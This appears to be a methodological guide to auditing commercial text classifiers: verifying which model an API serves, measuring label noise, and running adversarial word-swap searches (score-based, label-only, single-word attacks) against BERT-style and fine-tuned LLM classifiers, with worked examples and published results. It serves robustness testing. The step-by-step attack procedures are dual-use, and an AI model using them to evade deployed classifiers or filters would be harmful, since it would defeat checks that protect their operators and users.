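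The same weights, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 out of 100 on the same office tasks when run through three different hosts. The lowest-scoring host accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen, and the middle one cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between the upper two could partly be noise.

All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to companies and wrote the private test. They disclose this and ranked no Iterate products, but they gave the vendors no chance to reply before publication. They also withhold the third host's name because its terms forbid benchmarking, so that host's result is not fully identified by their own definition.

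The description of a text classifier should cover the model version, the access route, the threshold and everything that happens to a text before it reaches the model. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Any swap beyond that point would have left the score unchanged and made the classifier seem robust.

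The answer may also come from a component other than the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested language models with a safety filter in front and found that the filter produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals, depending on what text it received. They could tell the filter's refusals from the models' because they ran the filter themselves and knew its fixed refusal message.

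A spam-filtering service may label a message "spam" because of its classifier or because of a list of banned words, and the customer sees the same label either way. The analyst can check for a banned word by putting it into several harmless messages. If all of them come back as spam with the same score, a rule is probably responsible. The result then describes the service the customer buys, but it is only weak evidence about the fine-tuned model inside.

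### Records and control texts

The analyst starts by saving the exact text sent, the full raw response, the time, the account, the settings and any version name returned for every call. The analyst should also request a fixed version if customers can do so. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. They requested version 1.13.0 and confirmed that every response named it. However, a version name is only the vendor's claim about which model answered, and it may not cover the filter or the threshold.

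The analyst then sends a fixed set of control texts at the start, middle and end of the run. For long-running benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend that organisers rescore a control set whenever they add a model. If an update changes 2% of labels, a set of 100 random texts has an 87% chance of including at least one that changes, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. Including texts with scores near the threshold makes the set more sensitive, because smaller changes in score flip their labels.

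With score access, the pattern of changes often suggests a cause:

| What happens to the control texts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Labels change but scores stay the same | A new threshold |
| Nearly all scores change | New weights, precision or text preparation |
| Only texts with certain words change | A new rule or filter |
| Each text alternates between two scores | Two versions behind one endpoint |
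| Two accounts get different scores at the same hour | A gradual release, or special treatment of one account |

If the classifier changes during the run, the analyst should report the two periods separately or start again. Combining clean accuracy from the old version with attack results from the new one would give a robust accuracy that describes neither version.

### How often unchanged texts change label

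An unchanged classifier may give different answers for the same text because small rounding differences between servers can move a score across the threshold. The analyst measures this variation by sending the same texts again within minutes, when an update is unlikely.

Repeated queries can be misleading if the endpoint stores its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, whose test is described below, found that one of the hosts they examined disclosed such caching. A stored answer makes the noise look like zero and can hide an update to the model, so the analyst should also watch for suspiciously fast replies.

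Suppose the analyst sends 1,000 film reviews twice, unchanged, and 20 get a different label the second time. The analyst then replaces one word in each review with a synonym and sends the altered versions, and 50 get a different label from the original. The flip rate is 2% for the unchanged reviews and 5% for the altered ones.

It would be wrong to say that the swaps flipped 5% of the reviews. If the noise affects altered reviews equally and independently, and $a$ is the share of reviews whose label the swap really changed, then with two categories

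$$0.05 = a(1-0.02) + (1-a)\,0.02, \qquad a = \frac{0.03}{0.96} \approx 3.1\%.$$

Sampling error aside, the swap changed the answers for about 31 reviews. The calculation gives only the number, so to find out which reviews they were, the analyst can send both versions of all 50 several more times and compare the majority answers.

Even the 3.1% depends on the assumption about noise. A swap can move a score close to the threshold without crossing it, which makes the altered review more likely than the original to flip by chance. The analyst should therefore repeat a sample of all the altered reviews as well. If the originals went out on Monday and the altered versions on Thursday, a model update on Wednesday could explain the whole difference, so it is better to send the two sets mixed together.

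A 5% flip rate doesn't mean the classifier is robust on the other 95% of reviews, because the analyst tried only one version of each and a search might try hundreds. Some of the flips may also have corrected a wrong label.

A search makes noise much more dangerous, because it stops at the first flip. Two very different kinds of noise could produce the 2% in this example:

- Every review gets a stray label on 1% of calls. In a search of 100 calls, each review then has a 63% chance of at least one stray label, even if no swap has any effect.
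- Forty reviews sit exactly on the threshold and get either label at random, while the other 960 never change. A search can then produce false successes on only 4% of the reviews.

The analyst can usually tell these two cases apart by checking which reviews change label in repeated runs. In either case, the analyst should resend every apparent success before counting it.

Hu and colleagues sent each original and each altered text three times, and counted an attack as successful only if at least two answers to the original were right and at least two to the altered text were wrong. Jev got 4 of 2,388 repeated calls on unaltered texts wrong, or 0.17%, while the attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time. The 0.17% is probably too low for texts in general, since those calls covered only questions that Jev had already answered correctly twice. This underestimate hardly matters when attacks succeed 46.3%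 of the time, but it would matter for an attack with a 1% success rate.

### Ordinary accounts

The analyst next sends the control texts from an ordinary customer account and from one that the vendor could recognise, as close together in time as possible. This is possible only if the vendor's terms allow two accounts. If the recognisable account gets better answers, the analyst should base the result on the ordinary account and report the difference.

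The provider can also recognise a test from the texts, because hundreds of near-identical reviews in an hour do not look like a cinema chain's traffic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way a provider could defeat an audit, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for test prompts that look like ordinary use. This is fairly easy with control texts but usually impossible during a search for adversarial examples, so the analyst can resend a few of the successful examples later from a new account, mixed in with ordinary reviews.

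### Comparing the endpoint with a reference copy

If the vendor says it serves a public model, the analyst can download that model and compare its answers with the vendor's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a statistical test for this comparison, designed for language models that write text, where two runs of the same model can give different answers.

The test starts from the assumption that the endpoint and the reference copy produce every answer with the same probability. The analyst sends both the same prompts, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are. If the assumption holds, an answer from the endpoint should resemble one from the reference as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic is

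$$\widehat{D} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ},$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the same for the endpoint, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. It should be near zero if the sources match. For written text, Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers agree.

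To judge whether $\widehat{D}$ is too large to be due to chance, the analyst pools the answers, then repeatedly shuffles which source each one belongs to and recalculates $\widehat{D}$. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of the models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. A flag shows that the answers differ, but the cause could be compression, a software error or a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

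For a classifier, the similarity is simply 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the reference copy calls "One of the better movies she has delivered" positive ten times out of ten, and the endpoint calls it positive six times. Two reference answers always match, two endpoint answers match in 21 of 45 pairs, and answers from different sources match 60% of the time, so

$$\widehat{D} = 1 + 0.47 - 2 \times 0.60 = 0.27.$$

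Shuffling puts all four negative labels on the same side about 9% of the time, so this text alone is weak evidence. If the endpoint had returned negative all ten times, about one shuffle in 92,000 would separate the labels as completely. That one text would then be enough to show that the two differ, unless the ten answers were one stored answer repeated.

Most classifiers answer far more consistently than text generators. If each source always gives the same label when a text is repeated, the average $\widehat{D}$ is twice the share of texts on which the two sources disagree. The analyst can then use the budget for more texts instead of more repeats. The test needs more texts because a label carries much less information than a paragraph, and two different classifiers may agree on nearly every easy review. Scores, where available, reveal a difference much sooner.

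*Did the Model Change?* had earlier compared versions of hosted classifiers through their confusion matrices, which are tables of how often each true category receives each label. Its method chose samples adaptively and needed up to 90% fewer than random sampling. Comparing these tables suits a buyer who cares about error rates, but it can miss an update that corrects the labels of ten positive reviews and mislabels ten others. An analyst holding a list of adversarial examples would want to know about such an update.

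### When honest copies differ

A later paper, *API-TAIL* (2026) from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts of a text generator use different settings, so an auditor has to allow for a range of honest behaviour instead of relying on a single correct reference. Its researchers adapted the test of Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test to that range. With 200 requests per audit, neither adapted test ever detected a host that sent 10% of requests to another model. The researchers' own test detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and settings, but in one of the settings it never detected an older release of the same model that received 10% of requests. The company modified the rival tests itself, so its own test's advantage may be smaller when others make the comparison.

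Their test relies on the probability of each generated word, so it does not work on labels, but its allowance for differences between copies of the same model still applies. An analyst can run the reference classifier at several common precisions and text lengths and measure how often the copies disagree. Suppose they disagree on up to 1% of reviews, and a vendor sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that disagrees with the real one on 8%. The endpoint would disagree with the reference on about 0.8% of reviews, which is within the 1% allowance, so this comparison cannot expose the substitution.

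Testers of a resold service can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of language models, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise which model wrote an answer. They did not warn the resellers, who might have changed the endpoints in response. The researchers caution that passing in one period does not show which model answers later requests.

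Often no reference copy exists, because the vendor trained the classifier itself and nobody else sells it. The analyst can then use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest for tracking changes over time. Comparing answers from March and June, for example, can show that the service changed between those months, but not whether it ran the advertised model in March.

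## Choosing test texts and searching for failures with queries

Once the analyst knows which system is answering, they can work out most of what to send it from the claim under test. The cinema chain's claim specifies the texts (English film reviews of up to 300 words), the allowed changes (up to three synonym swaps) and the query budget (500 calls per review). It also implies an opponent who can call the endpoint hundreds of times per review and sees what a paying customer sees. Security researchers call a description of an opponent's aims, knowledge and means a threat model.

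Other claims need other tests. The claim that a classifier copes with typing errors involves no opponent, so the analyst adds errors at about the rate people make them and counts how many texts the classifier gets wrong. The claim that it works for all kinds of review needs a test on unaltered reviews of restaurants and phones. A program that reads scores and makes 500 calls is the wrong test if the only people with a reason to fool the classifier are individual reviewers who see a label and give up after ten attempts.

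A sensible query budget depends on the length of the texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *LBA* that the word-swapping attack TextFooler averaged 110 calls for film-review snippets of about 20 words and 733 for IMDB reviews of about 215 words. For a 300-word review, sending the original and then a version with each word deleted in turn takes 301 calls. Trying 50 replacements for each of three words brings the total to 451, so a budget of 500 covers little more than one full search.

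Many researchers limit the number of changed words to a percentage of the text, often 10%, which can leave short sentences untested. The invented sentence "One of the best films she has made" has eight words, so a 10% limit would allow no swaps, and the sentence would count as robust without a test. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving out sentences of ten words or fewer from one of their collections. That is reasonable, but the result then covers only longer sentences.

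The analyst should draw reviews at random from the kind the claim covers. Choosing reviews that look likely to cause failures may turn up more of them, but the share that fail would no longer estimate the failure rate for customers' reviews.

### Tests written in advance

The analyst can prepare all the texts before the first query (a fixed test) or use each answer from the classifier to help choose the next text (an adaptive search). *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit that separates the two methods. Its 80 text transformations, such as adding typing errors or translating a text into another language and back, never query the classifier, while its 16 attacks need the classifier's scores.

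The main kinds of fixed test reveal different faults:

| Test | Example | Correct label | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "One of the best flims she has made" | Positive | The classifier depends on exact spelling |
| Paraphrase | "She has rarely made a film this good" | Positive | It depends on stock phrases |
| Negation | "Nobody could call this one of the best films she has made" | Negative | It reacts to "best" and misses the context |
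| New topic | "One of the best kettles I have owned" | Positive | It depends on film vocabulary |
| Template | "The [acting, plot, music] was [superb, dreadful]" | Set by the adjective | It mishandles particular words or combinations |

Negation changes the correct label, so it is not a perturbation, and the analyst should report it separately from robust accuracy.

Templates come from CheckList, a testing method published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, and HateCheck later applied the idea to hate-speech classifiers. Templates make it easy to produce many sentences with known labels, but the resulting counts can be misleading. A template with 20 nouns and 10 adjectives gives 200 sentences. If the classifier fails on all 20 that contain "unmissable", the analyst has found one fault, not 20 independent ones. The 10% failure rate also applies only to the template, since no one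 knows how often customers write such sentences.

Fixed tests can find serious faults without any search. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five classifiers that sort Arabic tweets into positive and negative. Adding diacritics, the marks that show vowels, without regard to which letters mattered cut the accuracy of some models by 92%. Changing conjunctions in order of their importance to the prediction cut accuracy by at most 58%, and paraphrasing cut it by 76% on average. The original tweets contained no diacritics, so the models had probably seen few or none during fine-tuning. Different vowels can also change what an Arabic word means, so some altered tweets may have needed a different label.

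A fixed test is also easy to repeat. The analyst can send the same 1,000 texts to ten vendors, needs only the labels the classifiers return, and pays for one call per text. But passing it is weak evidence that a classifier withstands an attacker. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of the allowed versions of every review. A fixed test that sends one random version of each review finds failures on about 2% of the reviews. Someone who tries 200 random versions of a single review has a $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$ chance of finding a failure, if the errors are independent.

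### Searching with scores

With score access, the search does not have to rely on luck. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers against such searches, describes them in terms of a margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The search keeps a new version only if it lowers the margin, and succeeds when the margin falls below zero. For text, the standard procedure is:

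1. Send the original and record its score. If the label is already wrong, skip the text.
2. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls.
3. Take the word with the largest fall and look up possible replacements in a thesaurus or among words with similar vectors.
4. Discard replacements that spoil the grammar or the meaning. Software on the analyst's own computer can do this, so it uses no queries.
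5. Send each remaining version, keep the replacement that lowers the score most, and go on to the next word.
6. Stop when the label flips, the words run out or the budget is spent.

Here is the procedure on the invented film review, with invented scores:

| What the analyst sends | Positive score | Calls so far |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.95 | 1 |
| Eight versions, each with one word deleted | 0.58 without "best", 0.85 without "made", 0.88 without "films", at least 0.93 for the rest | 9 |
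| "finest", "greatest" or "better" for "best" | 0.93, 0.94, 0.60 | 12 |
| "delivered", "produced" or "created" for "made", keeping "better" | 0.54, 0.57, 0.58 | 15 |
| "movies" for "films", keeping "better" and "delivered" | 0.47 | 16 |

The filter has already removed "worst", which word vectors often place close to "best" because the two appear in similar sentences. At call 16 the classifier labels "One of the better movies she has delivered" negative, and the search stops. The analyst then resends the sentence to rule out noise and later checks that people still read it as positive.

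With a budget of 15 calls, this sentence would have counted as robust. If "pictures" was the other permitted substitute for "films", the sentence had $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ allowed versions, and the search sent only eight of them. The search is greedy and settles on the best swap for one word before moving to the next. Guo and colleagues point out that this can rule out combinations that would have worked. Perhaps "finest" and "pictures" together would have flipped the label, but the search dropped "finest" at call 12.

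### Finding influential words with fewer calls

Finding which words mattered took more than half of those 16 calls. In a long review, this step can use most of the budget. The BinarySelect method of Ghosh and Rusert shortens it by removing half the text at a time. On the film sentence, it would first remove "One of the best", then restore it and remove "films she has made". The score falls further without the first half, so the method splits that half into "One of" and "the best", then splits "the best" into single words. It finds "best" in six calls instead of eight.

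Finding the first influential word in a text of $n$ words takes about $2\log_2 n$ calls instead of $n$. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, Ghosh and Rusert measured an average of 17.2 calls, against 230.6 for deleting every word in turn. The method stores and reuses earlier scores, so finding the top ten words took 57 calls.

The words it finds are often different, though. For 583 of the 1,000 reviews, the word that mattered most when deleted alone was missing from BinarySelect's top ten. The effect on a complete attack against BERT, with up to 15 changed words per text, was as follows:

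| Texts | Average calls, word by word | Average calls, BinarySelect | Accuracy after attack, word by word | Accuracy after attack, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (about 215 words) | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| Yelp (about 157 words) | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| AG News (about 43 words) | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

On IMDB, BinarySelect used 45% fewer calls than the word-by-word search but made the classifier look much more robust. The implied attack success rates are 28% for BinarySelect and 44% for the word-by-word search, so each failure took roughly 610 calls to find with BinarySelect and 710 with the word-by-word search. BinarySelect is therefore the better choice on long texts for an analyst who wants many examples of failure for a fixed fee, though it has no advantage on short news items. The word-by-word search is better for finding the tightest limit on robust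 accuracy for a given set of reviews.

The saving disappears if the search may change any number of words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, both methods then reduced accuracy on IMDB to below 4%, but BinarySelect needed 526 calls and the word-by-word search 407. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found a better compromise, which is to locate the most influential sentence first and then test the words inside it. On the same kind of reviews, their method averaged 362 calls per successful attack, against 425 for the word-by-word search and 484 for BinarySelect, with success rates of 98% or 99% for all three. In this example, their method made 15% fewer calls than the word-by-word search. The saving of about a quarter that they advertise is relative to BinarySelect.

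### Searching with labels alone

With hard-label access, step 2 of the standard search no longer works, because the film sentence stays "positive" whichever word the analyst deletes.

Many label-only searches get around this by starting from a failure. They replace words at random until the label flips, then put the original words back one at a time, keeping each repair if the label stays wrong. Suppose random swaps flip the label of a 200-word review after changing 60 words. One round of repairs takes 60 calls. If the search keeps 40 of the repairs, the review still has 20 changed words, or 10%, and the search needs more calls to try closer synonyms for those.

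Liang and colleagues start from the original instead. Their method searches for a small set of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a set, it keeps those words, blanks out others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. In one film-review snippet, it selected "great" and "character", and would then try synonyms for those two. Each count takes several calls, whereas a score-based search gets some information about a word from one deletion. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a set that keeps the label 90% of the time from one that keeps it 80% of the time takes about 200 calls per set. The method uses much rougher estimates, but still reserves up to 80% of its budget for this stage.

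Finding a failure can take few queries, and the extra queries are needed to find one that changes the text only slightly. Guo and colleagues allowed 50 calls per short film review for TextFooler, which used the classifier's scores, and for five label-only methods. TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of the reviews and the label-only methods on 90.7%. The five have the same success rate because they share a random starting procedure, but they differ in how well they repair the text afterwards. Guo and colleagues' own method left 14% of the words changed, and the others left between 22% and 31%. When their method was allowed 100 calls, ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of a sample of its altered reviews. Many of the "failures" may therefore have been correct answers to reviews whose meaning had changed.

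Stricter limits lower the success rates considerably. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, accepted an altered text only if at most 10% of its words had changed and a program scored its similarity in meaning to the original at 0.9 or higher. They allowed 1,000 calls per text and ran up to three label-only methods in turn, each starting from the original text. They chose the sequence using 100 film reviews and a local BERT, then applied it unchanged to other texts and classifiers. The table compares this sequence with HQAAttack, its first method, used alone.

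| Texts | DistilBERT: HQAAttack alone | DistilBERT: OASIS sequence | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5: HQAAttack alone | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5: OASIS sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 43.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 32.5% | 36.8% | 40.4% | 41.2% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 55.6% | 61.2% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 73.9% | 75.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

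These are attack success rates, so hiding the scores did not make either classifier safe. The sequence raises the success rate of HQAAttack alone by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points, but even these gains are uncertain because one comparison gives an unexpected result. On the Yahoo questions, a different sequence that also began with HQAAttack succeeded against Qwen2.5 only 49.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for HQAAttack alone. The first method in a sequence has the whole budget available, so adding others after it should not reduce the success rate. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

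### Changing a single word

All of these searches work on one text at a time. Xu and colleagues instead looked for single words that make a classifier mislabel many texts. They had noticed that existing attacks often changed only one word and that the same words kept recurring. For example, a classifier repeatedly filed business news under technology when "online" was inserted.

For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, they define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when $w$ replaces some word in the sentence. Their robustness measure is

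$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w).$$

If a vocabulary had only three words, which could flip 50%, 10% and 0% of the sentences, the average would be 20% and $\rho$ would be 80%.

A classifier can have a high $\rho$ even when attacks on it usually succeed. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, Xu and colleagues measured a $\rho$ of 83.8%, yet their single-word attack succeeded 93.5% of the time. This is because $\rho$ averages over all words, including thousands that no attacker would use, while an attacker can choose a word that works. Correct flips also lower $\rho$. Replacing "best" with "worst" should change the label, so even a perfect classifier would have a $\rho$ below 100%.

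Chandler, in an account for MIT, writes that one-tenth of 1% of the 30,000-word vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The paper supports a different statement: the most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could change the labels of as many as 49.4% of the film-review sentences and 38.7% of the news texts. They cannot account for half of all the single-word reversals in the film-review test. With a $\rho$ of 83.8%, the average word flips 16.2% of sentences. Even if the top 0.1% flipped every sentence, their share of all reversals would be

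$$\frac{0.1\%}{16.2\%} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The words are still useful to a tester, who can try those 30 first.

Most analysts don't have enough access to find them. The exact calculation needs only labels, but a 30-word sentence has about 900,000 possible swaps, so testing 1,000 such sentences would take 900 million calls. That would cost $900,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand calls. Xu and colleagues ran the exact calculation on their own hardware, which took 115 hours on one graphics processor for the film reviews and 197 for the news. Their faster estimate uses gradients, so it needs the weights.

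Once the list exists, the attack itself takes much less work. It tries 50 powerful words at every position, for at most 1,500 calls on a 30-word sentence, and needs only the classifier's labels to show which words work. An analyst who doesn't have a paid classifier's weights could compute the list on a similar public model and then try the words on the paid service.

Xu and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on sentences with single-word changes. For BERT on news topics, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82.7% to 33.7% and slightly raised clean accuracy. On film reviews, BERT's rate fell from 93.5% to 61.8%, but DistilBERT's barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%. Chandler compares the 33.7% with a rate of 66% under competing methods. The 66% matches the result for a classifier retrained on random word changes.

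The retraining results also support testing on held-back texts. For BERT on film reviews, the estimated $\rho$ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on sentences from the training data, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on the test set. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.8% even though the single-word attack still fools the classifier on 61.8% of the test sentences it had labelled correctly.

### Avoiding a weak test

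The result of a single method may depend more on the method than on the classifier's robustness. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 12.5% for VIWHard and 73.9% for HQAAttack against DistilBERT on Yelp reviews, with the same limits and budget, so a tester who had tried only VIWHard would have thought the classifier fairly robust.

Several methods are better than one, provided they work differently. Chen and colleagues found that the three strongest methods on their local BERT tended to fool it on the same texts, so a weaker method that searches differently can find more new failures than another strong one. For a hosted classifier, a good mix would be a score-based search, a label-only search, a set of paraphrases and some examples that already fool a similar public model. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which takes the last approach, notes that both score-based and label-only searches need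 many calls. The label-only search is useful even when the endpoint returns scores, because a vendor can disrupt a score-based search by distorting the scores without changing the labels.

Each method should have its own call budget. When Chen and colleagues ran VIWHard before HQAAttack, the success rate against Qwen2.5 on the Yahoo questions was 27.3%, about half the rate for HQAAttack alone, probably because VIWHard had used up most of the calls. But testing three methods with 500 calls each simulates an attacker with 1,500 calls. If the robustness claim covers only 500, the analyst has to divide them between the methods or report the larger test separately.

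The next safeguard is a random baseline, which makes the same kinds of change under the same limits and budget but chooses the words at random. When Liang and colleagues replaced their chosen words with random ones, the success rate against an older type of network fell only from 50.6% to 46.0% on film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. If a targeted search does no better than the baseline, the search may have a bug, or the scores may carry little information. If both succeed often, the classifier is probably sensitive to ordinary rewording too, which matters even to a buyer who expects no attackers.

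The analyst should also run the whole procedure on a model known to be fragile, such as a plain fine-tuned BERT. TextFooler succeeded 72.4% of the time against one that Xu and colleagues had trained on film reviews. If the analyst's version of the attack succeeds on only 20% of similar sentences with the same limits, something is wrong with it, and a low success rate against the vendor's classifier would mean little. The local BERT should return only what the vendor's endpoint returns. If the vendor rounds its scores to two decimal places, for example, the local copy should too, because rounding can hide a fall of 0.004 from the search. A search that passes this check may still fail against a defence such as a built-in spelling corrector. Testing such a defence requires an attack designed around it.

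Finally, the analyst should report results at several query budgets, because a classifier that looks robust at a small budget can look fragile at a larger one. On short film reviews, Guo and colleagues measured success rates for TextFooler of 13.7% with 50 calls, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. The rate was still climbing at 150 calls, so 73.2% probably understates what an attacker could achieve with more. If the rate levels off, more calls using the same method would gain little, though a different method might still succeed.

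The analyst can often get the results for every budget from a single search, by running it with the largest budget and recording the call at which each label first flipped. In the film example, the label holds for any budget up to 15 calls and flips at 16. Methods whose search depends on the budget, such as the one by Liang and colleagues, have to be run again for each budget.

An analyst who wants to know what a larger query budget adds has to keep everything else the same, so comparing results from different papers is not enough. LeapAttack, a label-only method, succeeded against DistilBERT on SST-2 25.9% of the time with 100 calls when Liang and colleagues tested it, but only 18.7% of the time with 1,000 calls when Chen and colleagues did. The two groups share members and used the same names for the model and the dataset, so the drop must come from other differences, perhaps in the sentences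 they sampled or the filters they applied.

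## Checking that altered texts keep their correct label

A search program stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, even if the new answer is correct. A changed answer is a failure only if the original label is still correct for the altered text, which rules out changes such as replacing "best" with "worst".

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe attacks on BERT classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews, including one that kept a review's correct label and one that may not have. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when the attack program changed "film" to "films". The review is still negative, so this is a real failure. In the other example, the attack program TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling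 and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader's might too, so an analyst should not count this as a failure.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

An altered text can keep its correct label even if its meaning changes. If "films" becomes "plays" in the invented review, the sentence is about something else but is still positive. An alteration that preserves the meaning can also change the correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, yet a classifier that separates modern from early modern English should change its answer.

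An altered text must always keep its correct label, but it must also keep its meaning only if the claim being tested requires this. The cinema chain's claim does, because it allows words to be replaced only with synonyms.

The number of altered texts that count as valid can depend heavily on the standard used. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews of films and businesses, along with reviews altered by nine attacks that had fooled DistilBERT classifiers. People gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, close to the 88.78% for unaltered reviews. But when they saw TextFooler's texts beside the originals, their average rating for how well the meaning had survived was only 2.47 out of 4. The much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust!* (at least 96% invalid) also concerns meaning rather than labels.

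Other attacks did badly by either standard. People gave the correct label to 55.4% of the texts from BAE and from CLARE, two attacks that get their new words from a language model. Guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

### Loose and strict filters

Most search programs have filters that are meant to reject invalid changes. A common one turns the original and the altered text into vectors $u$ and $v$ and calculates their cosine similarity,

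$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The program drops any change that falls below a threshold. TextFooler applies one threshold to the swapped words and another to the sentence.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then used human ratings to choose higher similarity thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker but kept the same search method.

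| Texts | Attack success, loose filter | Attack success, strict filter | Meaning rating, loose | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

A critic could truthfully report 85.0% for the IMDB classifier, and its vendor could report 13.9%. The loose figure overstates fragility because it includes flips like the "motorbike" one, while the strict figure can understate it because a strict filter also rejects fair changes. For example, "She has rarely made a film this good" is a reasonable paraphrase of the invented review, but it shares so few words with the original that a threshold of 0.98 would probably reject it.

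Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. That may overstate their robustness when the labels are sentiments. If people still give the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, the share of film-review sentences on which the classifier genuinely fails is probably much nearer to 86.6% than to 10.6%. The comparison is rough because Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked a different model, used texts of at most 50 words and balanced their sample by the number of changed words.

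Other evidence suggests that valid failures are common. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words by hand while watching a sentiment classifier's response. They found a substantial number of changes that preserved the meaning but made the classifier mislabel the text.

Differences in filters also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than those of an older method, GeneticAttack, but its filter was also looser. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filter to both, GeneticAttack had a slightly higher success rate at both levels of strictness, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

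### What the automatic checks miss

Cosine similarity is a poor way to detect reversals of meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. With a similarity threshold of 0.60, the program missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

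A higher threshold would not have helped much. The harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, the program's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and faithful edits) never exceeded 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The similarity score mostly reflects how much of the wording changed. Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes only one word, while a faithful paraphrase can change almost every word. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

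Frias used small collections with a single annotator, and most of the material was unlike film reviews. Some similarity models were clearly better than others. When reversals and paraphrases changed the same amount of wording, the best two models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of pairs. An analyst who relies on a similarity filter should therefore first test it on a few dozen reversals of the kind that matter, such as "best" to "worst".

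Edit distance has a different weakness. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Turning "best" into "worst" takes three, and so does turning "best" into "finest". Dividing by the length of the longer sentence and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1 - \tfrac{3}{35} = 0.91 \quad \text{for "worst"}, \qquad 1 - \tfrac{3}{36} = 0.92 \quad \text{for "finest"}.$$

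The measure is still useful for catching garbled spelling, but it has no information about meaning.

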